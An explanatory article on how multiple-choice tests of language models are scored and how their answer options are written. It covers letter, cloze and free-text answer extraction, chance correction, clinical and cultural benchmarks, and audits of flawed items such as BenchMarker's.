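# Exact-match scoring and the design of answer options in multiple-choice tests of language models

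## How a multiple-choice response is marked right or wrong

In a multiple-choice test, a language model answers each question by choosing from a short list of options, and its score is based on how often it chooses the right one. Developers use these tests to compare models, and AI safety researchers use them to look for dangerous knowledge, social bias or a tendency to repeat popular falsehoods. A response usually earns one point if it matches the option marked correct in the answer key, and nothing otherwise. Educators call this number-right scoring, and people who test language models call it exact-match scoring. There are several ways to determine which option a model has chosen, and they can give different results.

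Each question in such a test, together with its options, is an item. The question part is the stem, the option that the authors marked as correct is the key, and the other options are distractors. As Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, put it, distractors should sound plausible and should test misunderstandings. Here is an invented item:

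What causes the phases of the Moon?

A. Clouds  
B. The Earth's shadow  
C. The changing angle from which we see its sunlit half  
D. The Moon's own rotation

The correct answer is C. Option B is a good distractor because people often think the Earth's shadow, which causes lunar eclipses, also causes the Moon's phases. Option A is a poor distractor because hardly anybody believes it.

A model's score on the whole test is its accuracy:

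accuracy = (number of items on which the recorded choice is the key) ÷ (number of items)

In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) write accuracy as a function of both the model and the procedure that turns its output into a choice. So, strictly speaking, a model has no accuracy on a test until somebody has chosen a procedure.

### From Kelly's reading test to MMLU

The multiple-choice format is a little over a century old. Frederick Kelly, an educator in Kansas, had written his dissertation on how much teachers' marks vary, and he wanted a test that was quicker to mark and left less to the marker's judgment. His Kansas Silent Reading Test of 1915 contained some of the first multiple-choice questions published, according to Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025) in *The History of Educational Measurement*. Davidson quotes one of Kelly's items in *A Short History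 of Standardised Tests*. It listed a cow, a tiger, a rat and a wolf and told children to draw a line around each animal that is useful on the farm. A child who drew the line under "cow" instead of around it got no credit, despite presumably knowing the answer. Kelly's rule therefore tested the ability to follow the format as well as knowledge, and tests of language models also mix the two.

The US Army took up the format during the First World War. Most parts of its Army Alpha intelligence test were multiple-choice, and the Army tested about 1.7 million men in all. Marking by hand limited how quickly tests could be graded until Reynold Johnson, a high-school science teacher in Michigan, built an electromechanical device that graded pencil-marked answer sheets. According to IBM's *Reynold B. Johnson*, the company hired him in 1934 and began selling the machine in 1937. (IBM credits the invention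 of the multiple-choice test to its consultant Benjamin Wood, but Kelly's items were in print two decades earlier.) E. F. Lindquist, who ran Iowa's school testing programme, later introduced the first optical scanner for grading answer sheets.

Computer scientists first borrowed multiple-choice questions from human exams, then began to write their own. The best-known test is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), released by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in 2020, which has four-option questions in 57 subjects. The format then spread quickly. Balepur and colleagues count 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's GPT-4 report as multiple-choice, and 79% of those on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models.

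### Three ways to record a choice

Given some text, a language model produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and it writes by choosing one token after another. Evaluators can either read the text the model writes or read the probabilities without having it write anything.

When an evaluator lets the model answer in free text, a program must find the chosen option in that text, a step called answer extraction. Suppose the prompt contains the stem and four lettered options, and the model writes, "The Sun always lights half of the Moon, and as the Moon circles the Earth we see more or less of that half. The answer is C." The simplest programs search for fixed patterns, such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. Such a program would record C, and the model would get the point. If the model had instead ended with "so it must be the third one", the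 search would have found nothing and the model would have scored zero. Some evaluators therefore use a second language model as the extractor, which handles loose phrasing better but makes errors of its own.

In letter scoring, the model doesn't write out an answer. The prompt again lists the lettered options, but it ends with "Answer:", and the program compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. The letter with the highest probability counts as the model's choice. Suppose B has a probability of 0.40 and C has 0.35. The program records B, which is wrong, so the same model that wrote a correct explanation earlier scores zero. The results differ because the written answer came after a sentence of reasoning, while letter scoring measures the probabilities before any reasoning.

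In option-likelihood scoring, also called cloze scoring, the prompt contains only the stem and "Answer:", without the list of options. The program then appends the text of each option in turn and computes how probable that text is as a continuation. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes the calculation, which adds up the logarithm of each token's probability given everything before it. For "The Earth's shadow", the four tokens might contribute −1.0, −1.7, −0.3 and −2.2, for a total of −5.2. The option with the highest total, the one closest to zero, counts as the choice.

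The table gives made-up figures for one model on the Moon item.

| Option | Probability of the letter | Log-probability of the option's text | Tokens | Log-probability per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Clouds | 0.03 | −4.0 | 1 | −4.0 |
| B. The Earth's shadow | 0.40 | −5.2 | 4 | −1.3 |
| C. The changing angle from which we see its sunlit half | 0.35 | −11.0 | 10 | −1.1 |
| D. The Moon's own rotation | 0.12 | −8.0 | 5 | −1.6 |

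The letter probabilities do not add up to 1 because the model gives some probability to other tokens. On the raw totals, the model's choice is "Clouds", the least plausible of the four options. Its lead of 7 in natural logarithms means that the model gives it about 1,100 times the probability of the key. This happens because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one, which puts long options at a disadvantage. The usual remedy is to divide each total by the option's length in tokens, characters or bytes. Dividing by tokens gives the last column, where the key has the highest score. So the written answer yields C, letter scoring B, raw option-likelihood scoring A, and length-normalised scoring C again.

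Option texts differ in how common they are as well as in length. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, objected that cloze scoring confuses how likely a text is as an answer with how likely it is as ordinary language. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for running these tests, gives the example of "Whirlpool bath", which is a less common phrase than "Bathtub" whatever the question. It handles such cases with another normalisation, which subtracts the log-probability that the option's text has without the stem. The result is how much more likely the stem makes the option. If "Clouds" has a log-probability of −7 after a bare "Answer:" and −4 after the Moon question, it has gained 3. If the key has gone from −25 to −11, it has gained 14 and wins. No normalisation is best on every test, and *In Case You Missed It*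 (2024) describes the choice among them as somewhat arbitrary, with consequences for which model ranks higher.

When the prompt leaves out the other options, their order can no longer influence the result, as *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out. But a question such as "Which of these is heaviest?" makes little sense without the list of options. In a hybrid method, the prompt lists the options without letters and the program still scores their full texts.

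All of these methods remain in use because none suits every model. Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, need answer extraction, as do the many commercial models whose developers do not reveal token probabilities. Token probabilities work better for base models, which have had no training in following instructions and often cannot produce a clearly formatted answer.

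The scoring methods also give different results on real test questions. Molfese and colleagues show a question about deserts where a model ended its answer with "The most probable answer may be C", which was correct. A human reader and a model-based extractor both recorded C, pattern search recorded nothing, and letter scoring recorded A. The differences can be large over a whole test. Biderman and colleagues ran several base models on the Challenge part of ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, using both probability methods. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with option-likelihood scoring and 72.4% with letter scoring. Falcon-7B, a model of about the same size, scored 40.2% and 25.9% respectively. The gap between the two models was about 10 points with option-likelihood scoring and more than 46 with letter scoring.

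A plausible explanation is that letter scoring also requires the model to connect its preferred answer to a label, which some models do badly. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, accordingly recommend the cloze format for small models early in training and find the lettered format increasingly competitive for larger ones. They also ranked six small Norwegian models under two evaluation set-ups and got largely opposite orders. The set-ups differed in normalisation, metric and averaging as well as format, so the reversal cannot be attributed to format alone.

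### Two meanings of "exact match"

The phrase "exact match" has two uses that can be confused. In a multiple-choice test, the program compares the option it recorded for the model with the key, so a response recorded as B earns no point if the key is C. In a test without options, the model writes a free response and a program compares it, character by character, with a reference string, usually after standardizing capitals and punctuation. If the reference is "carbon dioxide" and the model writes "CO2", the response is marked wrong. Test authors can list several acceptable references, but a correct response that isn't on the list will still be marked wrong.

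*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of score on the same questions for a one-billion-parameter model that the team trained on English text. On ARC-Easy, the easier part of the science questions, the model scored 71.6% with raw option-likelihood scoring, 66.6% after normalising by characters and 65.7% after normalising by tokens. When it had to write the answer and the program compared strings, it scored 33.1%. The drop must come partly from correct answers worded differently from the expected one and partly from a small model's real difficulty in producing an answer that it can pick out from a list, but the figures alone don't show how much each contributes.

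Matching an option avoids the wording problem at the marking stage, since the program only has to distinguish four choices. But as the Moon item showed, wording can still affect the result at the recording stage, where an option's probability depends on how its author phrased it.

### Chance level

Offering options lets a model be right by luck, which free response does not. With *n* options and one correct answer, blind guessing gives an expected accuracy of 1/*n*, called the chance level. This is 25% with four options and 10% with ten.

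The standard correction starts from a simple picture of the test-taker. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the items and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*. Solving for *k* gives:

corrected score = (accuracy − 1/*n*) ÷ (1 − 1/*n*)

A model with 70% accuracy on a four-option test gets a corrected score of (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.60. With the same accuracy on a ten-option test, it gets (0.70 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90, or about 0.67. Zero means chance and one means a perfect score, whatever the number of options, which makes it more reasonable to average scores over different kinds of tests. Qian and colleagues also set negative scores to zero, since a model can fall a little below chance by bad luck. On any one test, the correction doesn't change the order of the models, except for ties created by setting negative scores to zero. It rescales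 the total and does not discourage guessing, unlike negative marking, which takes points off for wrong answers.

Correcting for chance can make the effect of the recording method clearer. GPT-NeoX-20B, another base model that Biderman and colleagues tested, scored 26.6% on ARC-Challenge with letter scoring, which is indistinguishable from guessing, and 38.0% with option-likelihood scoring. After correction, the scores are about 2% and 17%. A reader who saw only the letter score would conclude that the model had learned almost no grade-school science.

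The formula also assumes that test-takers guess blindly, which they rarely do. Someone who can rule out two distractors on every item, such as "Clouds" and one other in the Moon item, and guesses between the remaining two options will average 50% on a four-option test. Their corrected score will be 33%, even though they didn't know a single answer outright. A model might do better without knowing any astronomy if it notices that the key tends to be the longest option, as it is in the Moon item. The correction for chance removes only the credit that comes from blind luck, so some credit for answers the test-taker doesn't know remains. Scoring can also make the opposite error and mark a test-taker wrong despite their knowledge. This happened under Kelly's rule when a child underlined the cow, and under letter scoring when a model that could explain the phases of the Moon was recorded as answering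 B. Disputes over exact-match scoring are largely about how common each error is and whether fixing one makes the other worse.

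## The case for counting only the keyed option

A model can express the same idea in many different words, so someone has to decide whether an answer that differs from the reference is still correct. The best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models, the same kind of system being tested. Biderman and colleagues call this difficulty the Key Problem of evaluation (the name is unrelated to answer keys). Human experts can judge the answers instead, but they are slow and expensive. Fixed options avoid the problem because the test writers decide what counts as correct before any model answers. Most arguments for exact-match scoring follow from this advantage.

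### Marking without a judge

One reason to prefer multiple choice, according to *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025), is that marking open answers can be difficult and subjective even for people. Language models can mark them instead, but Raschka writes in *Exact match vs LLM as a judge* that such judges can favour longer responses and that their verdicts can depend on the order of the candidate answers.

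A judge may also favour its own answers. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a test built from Brazilian university entrance exams, the model Sabiá-4 wrote the marking criteria and used them to mark 21 models, including itself. The authors acknowledge the potential circularity and say they chose Sabiá-4 partly because they had received credits to run it. They don't show that it favoured itself, but the scores don't rule that out.

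Evaluators can reduce these biases, though it takes work. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes using panels of three judges from different developers, meant to reduce bias towards a judge's own model family. It also describes adjusting scores for length on a test of medical conversations. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests knowledge of the foundations of early literacy, uses the majority decision of three judges to grade short answers. For multiple-choice items, it uses six text patterns that cover the common ways of stating a choice, and sends a judge only the answers that fit none of them.

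A mechanical rule also gives the same response the same mark every time. Nathan Lambert, in his course on training models with human feedback, describes comparing option probabilities as fully deterministic, because the model doesn't sample any text. If the model writes out its answer instead, the marking is still repeatable, but the model may choose a different option next time.

### Guessing, hedging and precision

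The chance level of a multiple-choice test is known in advance, but free responses have no such figure because nobody knows beforehand how often a judge will accept a vague answer. Suppose a model explains the phases of the Moon by saying that they "have to do with the positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon, and partly with the Earth's shadow". A lenient judge might accept this, but a strict one would not. If the model instead has to choose between the Earth's shadow and the changing angle of view, it can't get the mark by mentioning both.

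Options also show how precise an answer has to be. If the question is "Where was Mozart born?", a model might reasonably write "Austria" when the reference is "Salzburg". The options Salzburg, Vienna, Graz and Linz show that the question asks for a city. Critics of multiple choice acknowledge this problem. *It is time to move on from MCQs for LLM Evaluations*, a summary by researchers who want to remove the options, advises question writers to make each question specific enough that all correct answers mean the same thing, or else to list every correct answer. This takes more work but, unlike the list of cities, doesn't reveal the answer to the model.

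### Replacing free text with options in AusClinBench

In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) had to choose between changing his marking rule and changing his questions. Epstein, a general practitioner in Melbourne, tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises and which vaccines it funds for whom. For each question, the models filled in a form with one or more fields. Of the 228 fields in the current version, 103 require a number, 85 a yes or no, 14 a choice from a list and 26 free text. A response is correct only if every field matches the key exactly, with no partial credit and no model acting as a judge. The models being tested can decline to answer.

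Each model answered every question twice, once unaided and once with the text of the relevant rule. Epstein classed a question as a reasoning failure if the model got it wrong both times, since having the rule had not led it to the right answer. An early version of the test produced 168 reasoning failures among 3,042 pairs of answers, or 5.5%. He read the answers for most of these failures and found that many were correct but worded differently from the key. Models had written "the entire limb" where the key was "entire\_limb", and "only if clinically necessary" where the key was "clinically necessary". One range of numbers was marked wrong because it contained the wrong kind of dash.

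Epstein kept exact match and gave eleven such items fixed options, two before he counted the 168 failures and nine afterwards. He took the distractors from models' answers in earlier runs, or from real alternatives within the same rule, so that the items wouldn't become trivial. Reasoning failures on the nine items fell from 107 to 16, which brought the total from 168 to 77.

Some of that fall came from removing a penalty for wording. A simple program that ignores capitals, underscores, dashes and leading articles would have marked 25 of the 107 failures correct. Most of the others were paraphrases, which Epstein thinks only a person can judge. But recognising an answer in a list is also easier than producing it, and he concludes that his data can't separate the two effects. On one converted item, unaided accuracy rose from 0% to 96%, with 27 of 28 models correct. The models may have already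 known the answer but worded it differently, or they may have found it only because it was listed. A clinician could probably find out which by rereading the earlier free-text answers to that item.

Some converted items were still hard with answer options. One depends on a clause containing the words "unless there are exceptional circumstances". Only 15 of 28 models got it right even with the clause supplied, and the other 13 all chose "no exception applies". No model could answer another item, about a code for subsidised medicines, without help.

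In his list of limitations, Epstein writes: "Exact match is harsh, and in eleven items it was wrong." His remedy had drawbacks too. Models can now guess on the converted fields, where the chance of guessing correctly rose from zero to between 1.3% and 25%. He multiplies the chances for items with several fields, so a guesser has a 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 chance on an item with a yes-or-no field and a four-option field. Every model's unaided score also rose by 0.3 to 4.8 points, and Epstein warns against comparing scores from before and after the change.

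### Answers that are close in meaning but wrong

Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, give a different reason for exact matching: two answers can be close in meaning even though only one is correct. Their competition tested knowledge of everyday life in more than 30 combinations of language and culture, with questions such as what schoolchildren in a country most often eat as a snack. Native speakers supplied the reference answers. In the short-answer track, a program compared each response with those answers, ignoring differences in accent marks and word endings in the languages that needed it.

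The organisers avoided measures of semantic similarity, which score two texts by how close they are in meaning. They gave the example of having a croissant, cake or bread for breakfast, which are similar answers, though only one may be true of a particular culture. They also counted "fruit" and "mango" as different answers when they grouped the native speakers' responses.

This is a good argument against scoring by closeness, but a weaker one against using a judge to decide whether two answers are the same, since a competent judge would know that a croissant isn't a cake. String matching also rejected many correct answers. When one team had people mark its system's answers in Farsi, where words take many forms, they scored the system 18 percentage points higher than the program had. Ousidhoum and colleagues acknowledge that marking short answers remains an open problem.

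In the multiple-choice track, the four options came from different countries or regions, and the key was the answer that most native speakers from the relevant region had given. A similar but culturally wrong answer could therefore appear as a distractor, and no program had to interpret a model's wording. The track was also much easier, with GPT-4.1, which the organisers ran for comparison, averaging 92.7% on multiple choice and 59.5% on short answers, although the two averages cover different sets of languages.

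### Whether the format of an answer should count

Some evaluators go further and give no mark for a correct choice in the wrong format. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions. If a response doesn't contain "Answer:" followed by a letter, it gets no mark. Three older models scored between 13% and 15%, well below the chance level of 25%. A model that guessed blindly and put 60% of its answers in the right format would score 15%. Under a strict format rule, the expected score from blind guessing is no longer known in advance, because it depends on how often the model follows the format.

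The argument for strict scoring is that following the answer format is itself a useful skill. Other software often reads what a model writes, and a program that expects a single letter can't use a paragraph. Users also want models to follow explicit instructions. Formatting can greatly affect scores. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a linguistic reasoning competition, the scoring program compares answers by position, so a model that omits a line can lose credit for the whole set of answers even if the later ones are right. Lightly cleaning the output raised one Claude Opus run's score from 61.0 to 75.1.

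But a reader who sees only the 61.0 can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from linguistics and how much from formatting. Mixing the two can also be unfair to some kinds of model. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, reports that smaller models and models with extra medical training were more likely to ignore formatting instructions. A strict rule would have understated the medical knowledge of the models trained for medicine, so *Medmarks* accepts the letter, the exact text of the option, or both.

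A test can measure the two skills separately. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* never counts an unreadable multiple-choice answer as wrong. It records whether a text pattern or the fallback judge found each choice, so readers can distinguish strict scores from those that relied on the judge, and it reports how many answers it excluded.

### Multiple choice as a cheap substitute

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators* that multiple choice could replace certain free-response tests. They ran 60 open models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems to which models write out their solutions, and found that the marking program couldn't read a good share of the answers it had marked wrong. They then turned each problem into a multiple-choice item, using the models' own wrong answers as distractors, and scored the answers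 by letter. One model with 32 billion parameters took 13 minutes to complete the new test, compared with seven hours for the original on the same machine.

The models' scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.88, depending on the number of options. With four options, changing the distractors and their order moved a model's score by only about one point (the average standard deviation over ten versions). Zhang and colleagues also tried using random numbers near the correct answer as distractors. Scores were just as stable, but their average correlation with scores on the original test fell from 0.86 to 0.71. A test can therefore give very stable scores and still be a poorer measure of the ability that the original test measures.

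The correlations are less impressive than they look, because the models ranged from 60 million to 72 billion parameters, and almost any reasonable test will separate models that differ so much in size. The speed also came from not letting the models write out their working. The best model, LLaMA-3 70B Instruct, scored only 61.1% on this grade-school maths, and two of the weaker models chose only B or C on a thousand problems.

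In *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) reached a less favourable result. They tested nine models in Chinese and English and found a relatively low correlation between multiple-choice and long written answers to identical questions. The two findings are compatible because Zhang and colleagues compared whole-test scores on problems with short, unique answers, and said their method applied only to such problems, while Li and colleagues compared the answers themselves and asked for long ones.

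A later study, *From Understanding to Generation* (Hangya, Küch and Gold, 2025), made a more modest claim. It converted free-response tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and reading to multiple choice, and followed eight base models of up to about 7 billion parameters through their training. Scores on the multiple-choice versions generally rose and fell with scores on the originals, and the multiple-choice versions were on average more than 35 times faster to run. Hangya and colleagues recommend them for monitoring a model during training, but say they don't want to replace free-response tests.

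The cost saving mattered more in 2024 than it does now. Reasoning models write at length before they choose an option, so offering options no longer keeps their answers short. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) also disputes the claim that comparing answers by meaning costs more than multiple choice. Artificial Analysis still uses multiple choice for some tests, including one in 16 languages, but not for any of the nine tests in its main index.

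### What exact-match scoring depends on

The case for exact-match scoring holds only if each item has one defensible key, the program records the model's choice correctly and the options don't reveal the key. AusClinBench had a faulty key for one item, about how long a teenager needs preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever. Epstein had written the key from a 2017 review, but the Australian guideline had changed in 2020. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current answer and were marked wrong, while eight gave the outdated answer and were marked right. Because the scoring rule is mechanical, he was able to correct the key and rescore the stored answers without running any model again. Agreement among models would not have been a reliable sign of the error, because on another item eight of nine models agreed on an answer that the official source contradicts. Ousidhoum and colleagues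 had native speakers check each multiple-choice item and flag any with more than one correct option.

Recording errors are avoidable, at least with some current models. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) used option probabilities when the models answered directly, so no answer had to be extracted from text. When the models reasoned first, a program searched for a final line with the chosen letter and found a valid answer every time.

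Keeping the options from revealing the key is harder. Epstein noticed that he had usually written the key first, so he listed the options alphabetically in the prompt. That removes the clue from position, but not clues from length or wording.

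## The case for keeping the format and rewriting the options

People who write exams for students have long had rules against clues of this kind. Balepur and colleagues argued in 2025 that people who write tests for language models should adopt those rules instead of giving up on multiple choice. They would rather have models write or explain their answers in many tests, and would keep multiple choice mainly for reading comprehension and for tasks that consist of comparing given answers. But they call the existing tests "flawed but fixable", because many of the faults lie in individual items, which test writers can correct or throw out.

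Some of their remedies concern how authors write a test. One is to have the same person or program write all the options of an item. In HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text, people wrote the right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a model can choose by style instead of sense. Another remedy is to write pairs of items with identical options but different correct answers. One such pair offers "the sun" and "rain" both for a question about what some aerosols block and for a question about what increases moisture. A model that ignores the question will give the same answer twice and get only one right.

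Another remedy, item response theory, uses the results of many models to find bad items. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A program estimates all three from the table of right and wrong answers. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, a model of ability 1 has a 73% chance of being right and a model of ability −1 has a 27% chance. If *a* is negative, the weaker model is more likely to be right, which often means the key is wrong or the stem is ambiguous. The success rate alone would not reveal this, because an item that only the best model gets right has the same success rate as one that only the worst model gets right. The method can find items to remove,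 but somebody still has to write better ones.

### Rules for writing options

Most of the educators' rules are easiest to understand from items that break them. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from well-known tests of language models.

Options should be similar in length and detail. Test writers often add qualifications to the key so that nobody can dispute it but leave the distractors short, which makes the longest option a good guess. One item in the collection has the option "a violent disturbance of the atmosphere with high winds" alongside "a large jet engine".

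The options should also be similar in content. In one question about what belongs in a recycling bin, the options are used motor oil, a used soda can, used styrofoam plates and leftover medicine. The soda can is the only drink container, so a test-taker could choose it as the odd one out without reading the stem.

Every option should fit the stem grammatically. One stem about the Moon ends with the word "the", and one of its options is "mars". A test-taker can rule that option out without knowing any astronomy.

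Distractors should be plausible. One maths item asks for a probability and includes 1.5 as an option, which can't be a probability. Like "Clouds" in the Moon item, this option only makes guessing easier.

Each question should have exactly one right answer. A question about where to get something made of wool that can't be worn breaks this rule by offering both a fabric store and a clothing factory. Questions about feelings are especially likely to have more than one right answer. Balepur and colleagues (2025) reproduce one about how somebody feels after retaking a test they had failed. The answer key gives "accomplished", but the readers who rated the options found "proud" the most plausible.

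"All of the above" gives hidden credit for partial knowledge. A test-taker who recognises two options as true can choose it without knowing anything about the third, and one who spots a single false option can rule it out. Similarly, if the options for the capital of Australia are Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and "none of the above", a person can get the mark without ever having heard of Canberra. "None of the above" is still useful when evaluators want to know whether a model detects that the right answer is missing.

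### Repairing a badly written item

Here is an invented item that breaks most of these rules. The key is A.

Water on a high mountain boils below 100 °C because of an

A. air pressure lower than at sea level, which lets water molecules escape more easily  
B. magnet  
C. thin atmosphere  
D. all of the above

The stem ends in "an", which fits only option A. Rewriting it as a full question, such as "What property of mountain air makes water boil below 100 °C?", removes that clue and lets the test-taker know what to think about before reading the options.

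Option C is also correct, because the thin atmosphere is the reason for the low pressure. A model that chose it would lose the point despite understanding the physics. A common mistake makes a better distractor, so C becomes "its lower temperature". Nobody would choose the magnet, and "its lower humidity" can replace it. Option D then has to go, since a test-taker who can rule out any one option can also rule out "all of the above". Many people believe that mountain air contains a smaller share of oxygen, which is false, so that can take its place. Finally, the key is far longer than the rest and includes an explanation that the others lack. Cutting it to "its lower pressure" gives:

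What property of mountain air makes water boil below 100 °C?

A. Its lower pressure  
B. Its lower temperature  
C. Its lower humidity  
D. Its lower share of oxygen

A model that had picked the longest option would now probably do worse on this item, and one that had picked the thin atmosphere would do better. Any proposed change to a test can usefully be judged by which models' scores it raises or lowers. Removing a clue should lower the scores of models that relied on it, and removing an ambiguity should raise the scores of models that knew the answer. A change that lowers every model's score may have removed a clue, but it may also have made the task harder or added new errors.

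### How BenchMarker checks a test

The BenchMarker toolkit uses language models to look for three kinds of flaw. To check whether an item has leaked, it searches the web for the stem and key, and a judge model decides whether the results contain the item itself, not just the relevant fact.

It checks for writing errors with 19 rules that Marie Tarrant and colleagues used in a 2006 study of nursing exams. These include the rules above, except that similar content has no rule of its own. Six others concern the stem, which should ask one focused question, state the whole problem, use clear language and avoid unnecessary information, negative wording and blanks. The remaining seven concern the options, which should list numbers in order and avoid vague words, absolute words, combinations such as "A and B only", logical clues, keys that repeat words from the stem, and what educators call convergence.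 For example, if the options are a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a green triangle, the red circle shares a feature with two others, and a shrewd guesser will pick it because test writers often make distractors by varying the key. A judge model checks each rule separately, using a definition and six examples.

The third check looks for shortcuts. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are given only the options, and each chooses one and guesses the question. A judge then compares the guessed question with the real one. BenchMarker records a shortcut if at least two of the three models choose the key but guess the wrong question. In the recycling item, a model that picks the soda can because it is the only drink has used a shortcut. Balepur and colleagues consider a model that infers the question is about recycling to have more or less answered the original item. The check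 therefore reports far fewer shortcuts than a plain choices-only test would.

They ran the three checks on up to 1,000 items from each of 12 tests.

| Test | Source of the items | Found online | With a shortcut | Average share of rules broken | Breaking two or more rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAT maths | Student exams | 24% | 21% | 5% | 25% |
| ARC | Student exams | 39% | 6% | 8% | 43% |
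| AQuA | Student exams | 17% | 20% | 9% | 44% |
| MMLU | Student exams | 45% | 9% | 12% | 64% |
| SuperGPQA | Experts with a model | 6% | 10% | 18% | 77% |
| OpenBookQA | Crowdworkers | 4% | 21% | 21% | 90% |
| PIQA | Crowdworkers | 5% | 20% | 21% | 93% |
| SocialIQA | Crowdworkers | 0% | 23% | 26% | 95% |
| QASC | Crowdworkers | 6% | 4% | 26% | 97% |
| CommonsenseQA | Crowdworkers | 6% | 4% | 27% | 96% |
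| TruthfulQA | Its authors | 47% | 6% | 28% | 97% |
| HellaSwag | A model | 0% | 14% | 42% | 100% |

Items from student exams have the fewest writing errors, but many of them are online, often as flashcards or on tutoring sites. In the other tests, the most common errors are stems that don't state the whole problem (61% of items) and implausible distractors (56%).

### How far to trust the audit

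Balepur and colleagues compared the judge models with 8,042 human labels. They report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The best judge agreed with the human label on 82% of shortcut decisions (κ = 0.61). The best judge for writing errors also reached 82% (κ = 0.53), though a program that never reported an error would have reached 74%. For leaked items, the best combination of search engine and judge reached 71% (κ = 0.44). The human labels aren't perfect either, since a second annotator who relabelled a sample agreed with the first about 84% of the time on leaks and shortcuts.

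This level of agreement is high enough to compare tests, but too low to establish that a single item is flawed. The last column of the table is especially sensitive to false alarms because each item goes through 19 checks. If a judge wrongly marked 5% of the rules an item obeys as broken, and these mistakes were independent, about a quarter of flawless items would appear to break two or more rules, the rate the audit found for the SAT. The rules also differ in importance. An item with its numbers out of order counts as much as an item with two correct answers, although only the second flaw can make a model lose the point when it knows the material.

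In the audit, ten models averaged 75% on items with two or more writing errors and 83% on the rest. They did better on items that were online (81%, against 76% on the others), and about equally well on items with and without shortcuts. Removing the online items or those with shortcuts did not change the models' ranking. Removing the items with two or more writing errors moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from second to fourth, which were larger changes than those from removing items at random. However, the top three models were originally within 1.3 points of each other. The badly written items may also have been harder for reasons unrelated to their wording. To find out, researchers would have to correct those items and test the models on them again.

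### What happened when test makers rewrote their items

MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU released in 2024, increased the number of options from four to ten. Language models wrote the additional distractors. MMLU-Pro also added questions that require more reasoning. The ten models in the BenchMarker study averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro.

Only a little of that drop comes from the lower chance level. After correction for guessing, the scores are about 72% and 59%, a difference of 13 points instead of 16. Some of the rest comes from faults in the new distractors. Balepur and colleagues found that the share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct answer from 10% to 22%. For example, one item asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", and a model added the distractor "does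 not change", which is also correct. If a model that knows the answer chooses evenly between two correct options, the 12-point increase in such items would lower its score by about 6 points. This estimate is rough because it relies on an imperfect judge, but it suggests that a good part of the drop reflects errors in the test. The shortcut rate didn't improve either. It was 12% for both versions in this comparison, although the main audit had put MMLU at 9%.

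GoldenSwag, a corrected version of HellaSwag, instead raised average accuracy from 78% to 84%. The share of items with several correct answers fell from 18% to 4%, and the share with options of unequal length fell from 52% to 43%. At least some of the models' mistakes on HellaSwag therefore probably came from flaws in the test. But the share of items with grammatical mismatches rose from 68% to 79%, perhaps because a program selected the items.

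Language models don't yet repair flawed items well. Balepur and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Qwen-235B items from TruthfulQA with a list of the errors that BenchMarker had found, and asked for corrected versions. The share of items that broke two or more rules fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten items had a new error. The judges may have flagged some of these errors wrongly. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human editor would check the new version and revise it again.

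### Changing only the length

In *Stress Testing Generalization*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the equal-length rule on its own. They had GPT-4o write longer versions of MMLU options without adding hints, so that "Paris" might become "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine". People who checked 100 of the rewritten items found that the meaning had changed in only one. The models then answered the items with either the key or one distractor lengthened.

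The smallest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, scored 60.3% on the original items, 89.0% with a longer key and 36.3% with a longer distractor. GPT-4o's scores varied much less, at 85.2%, 89.7% and 83.3%. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose with the length of the key, from 70.0% when the longer version had under 10 words to 84.0% when it had more than 20.

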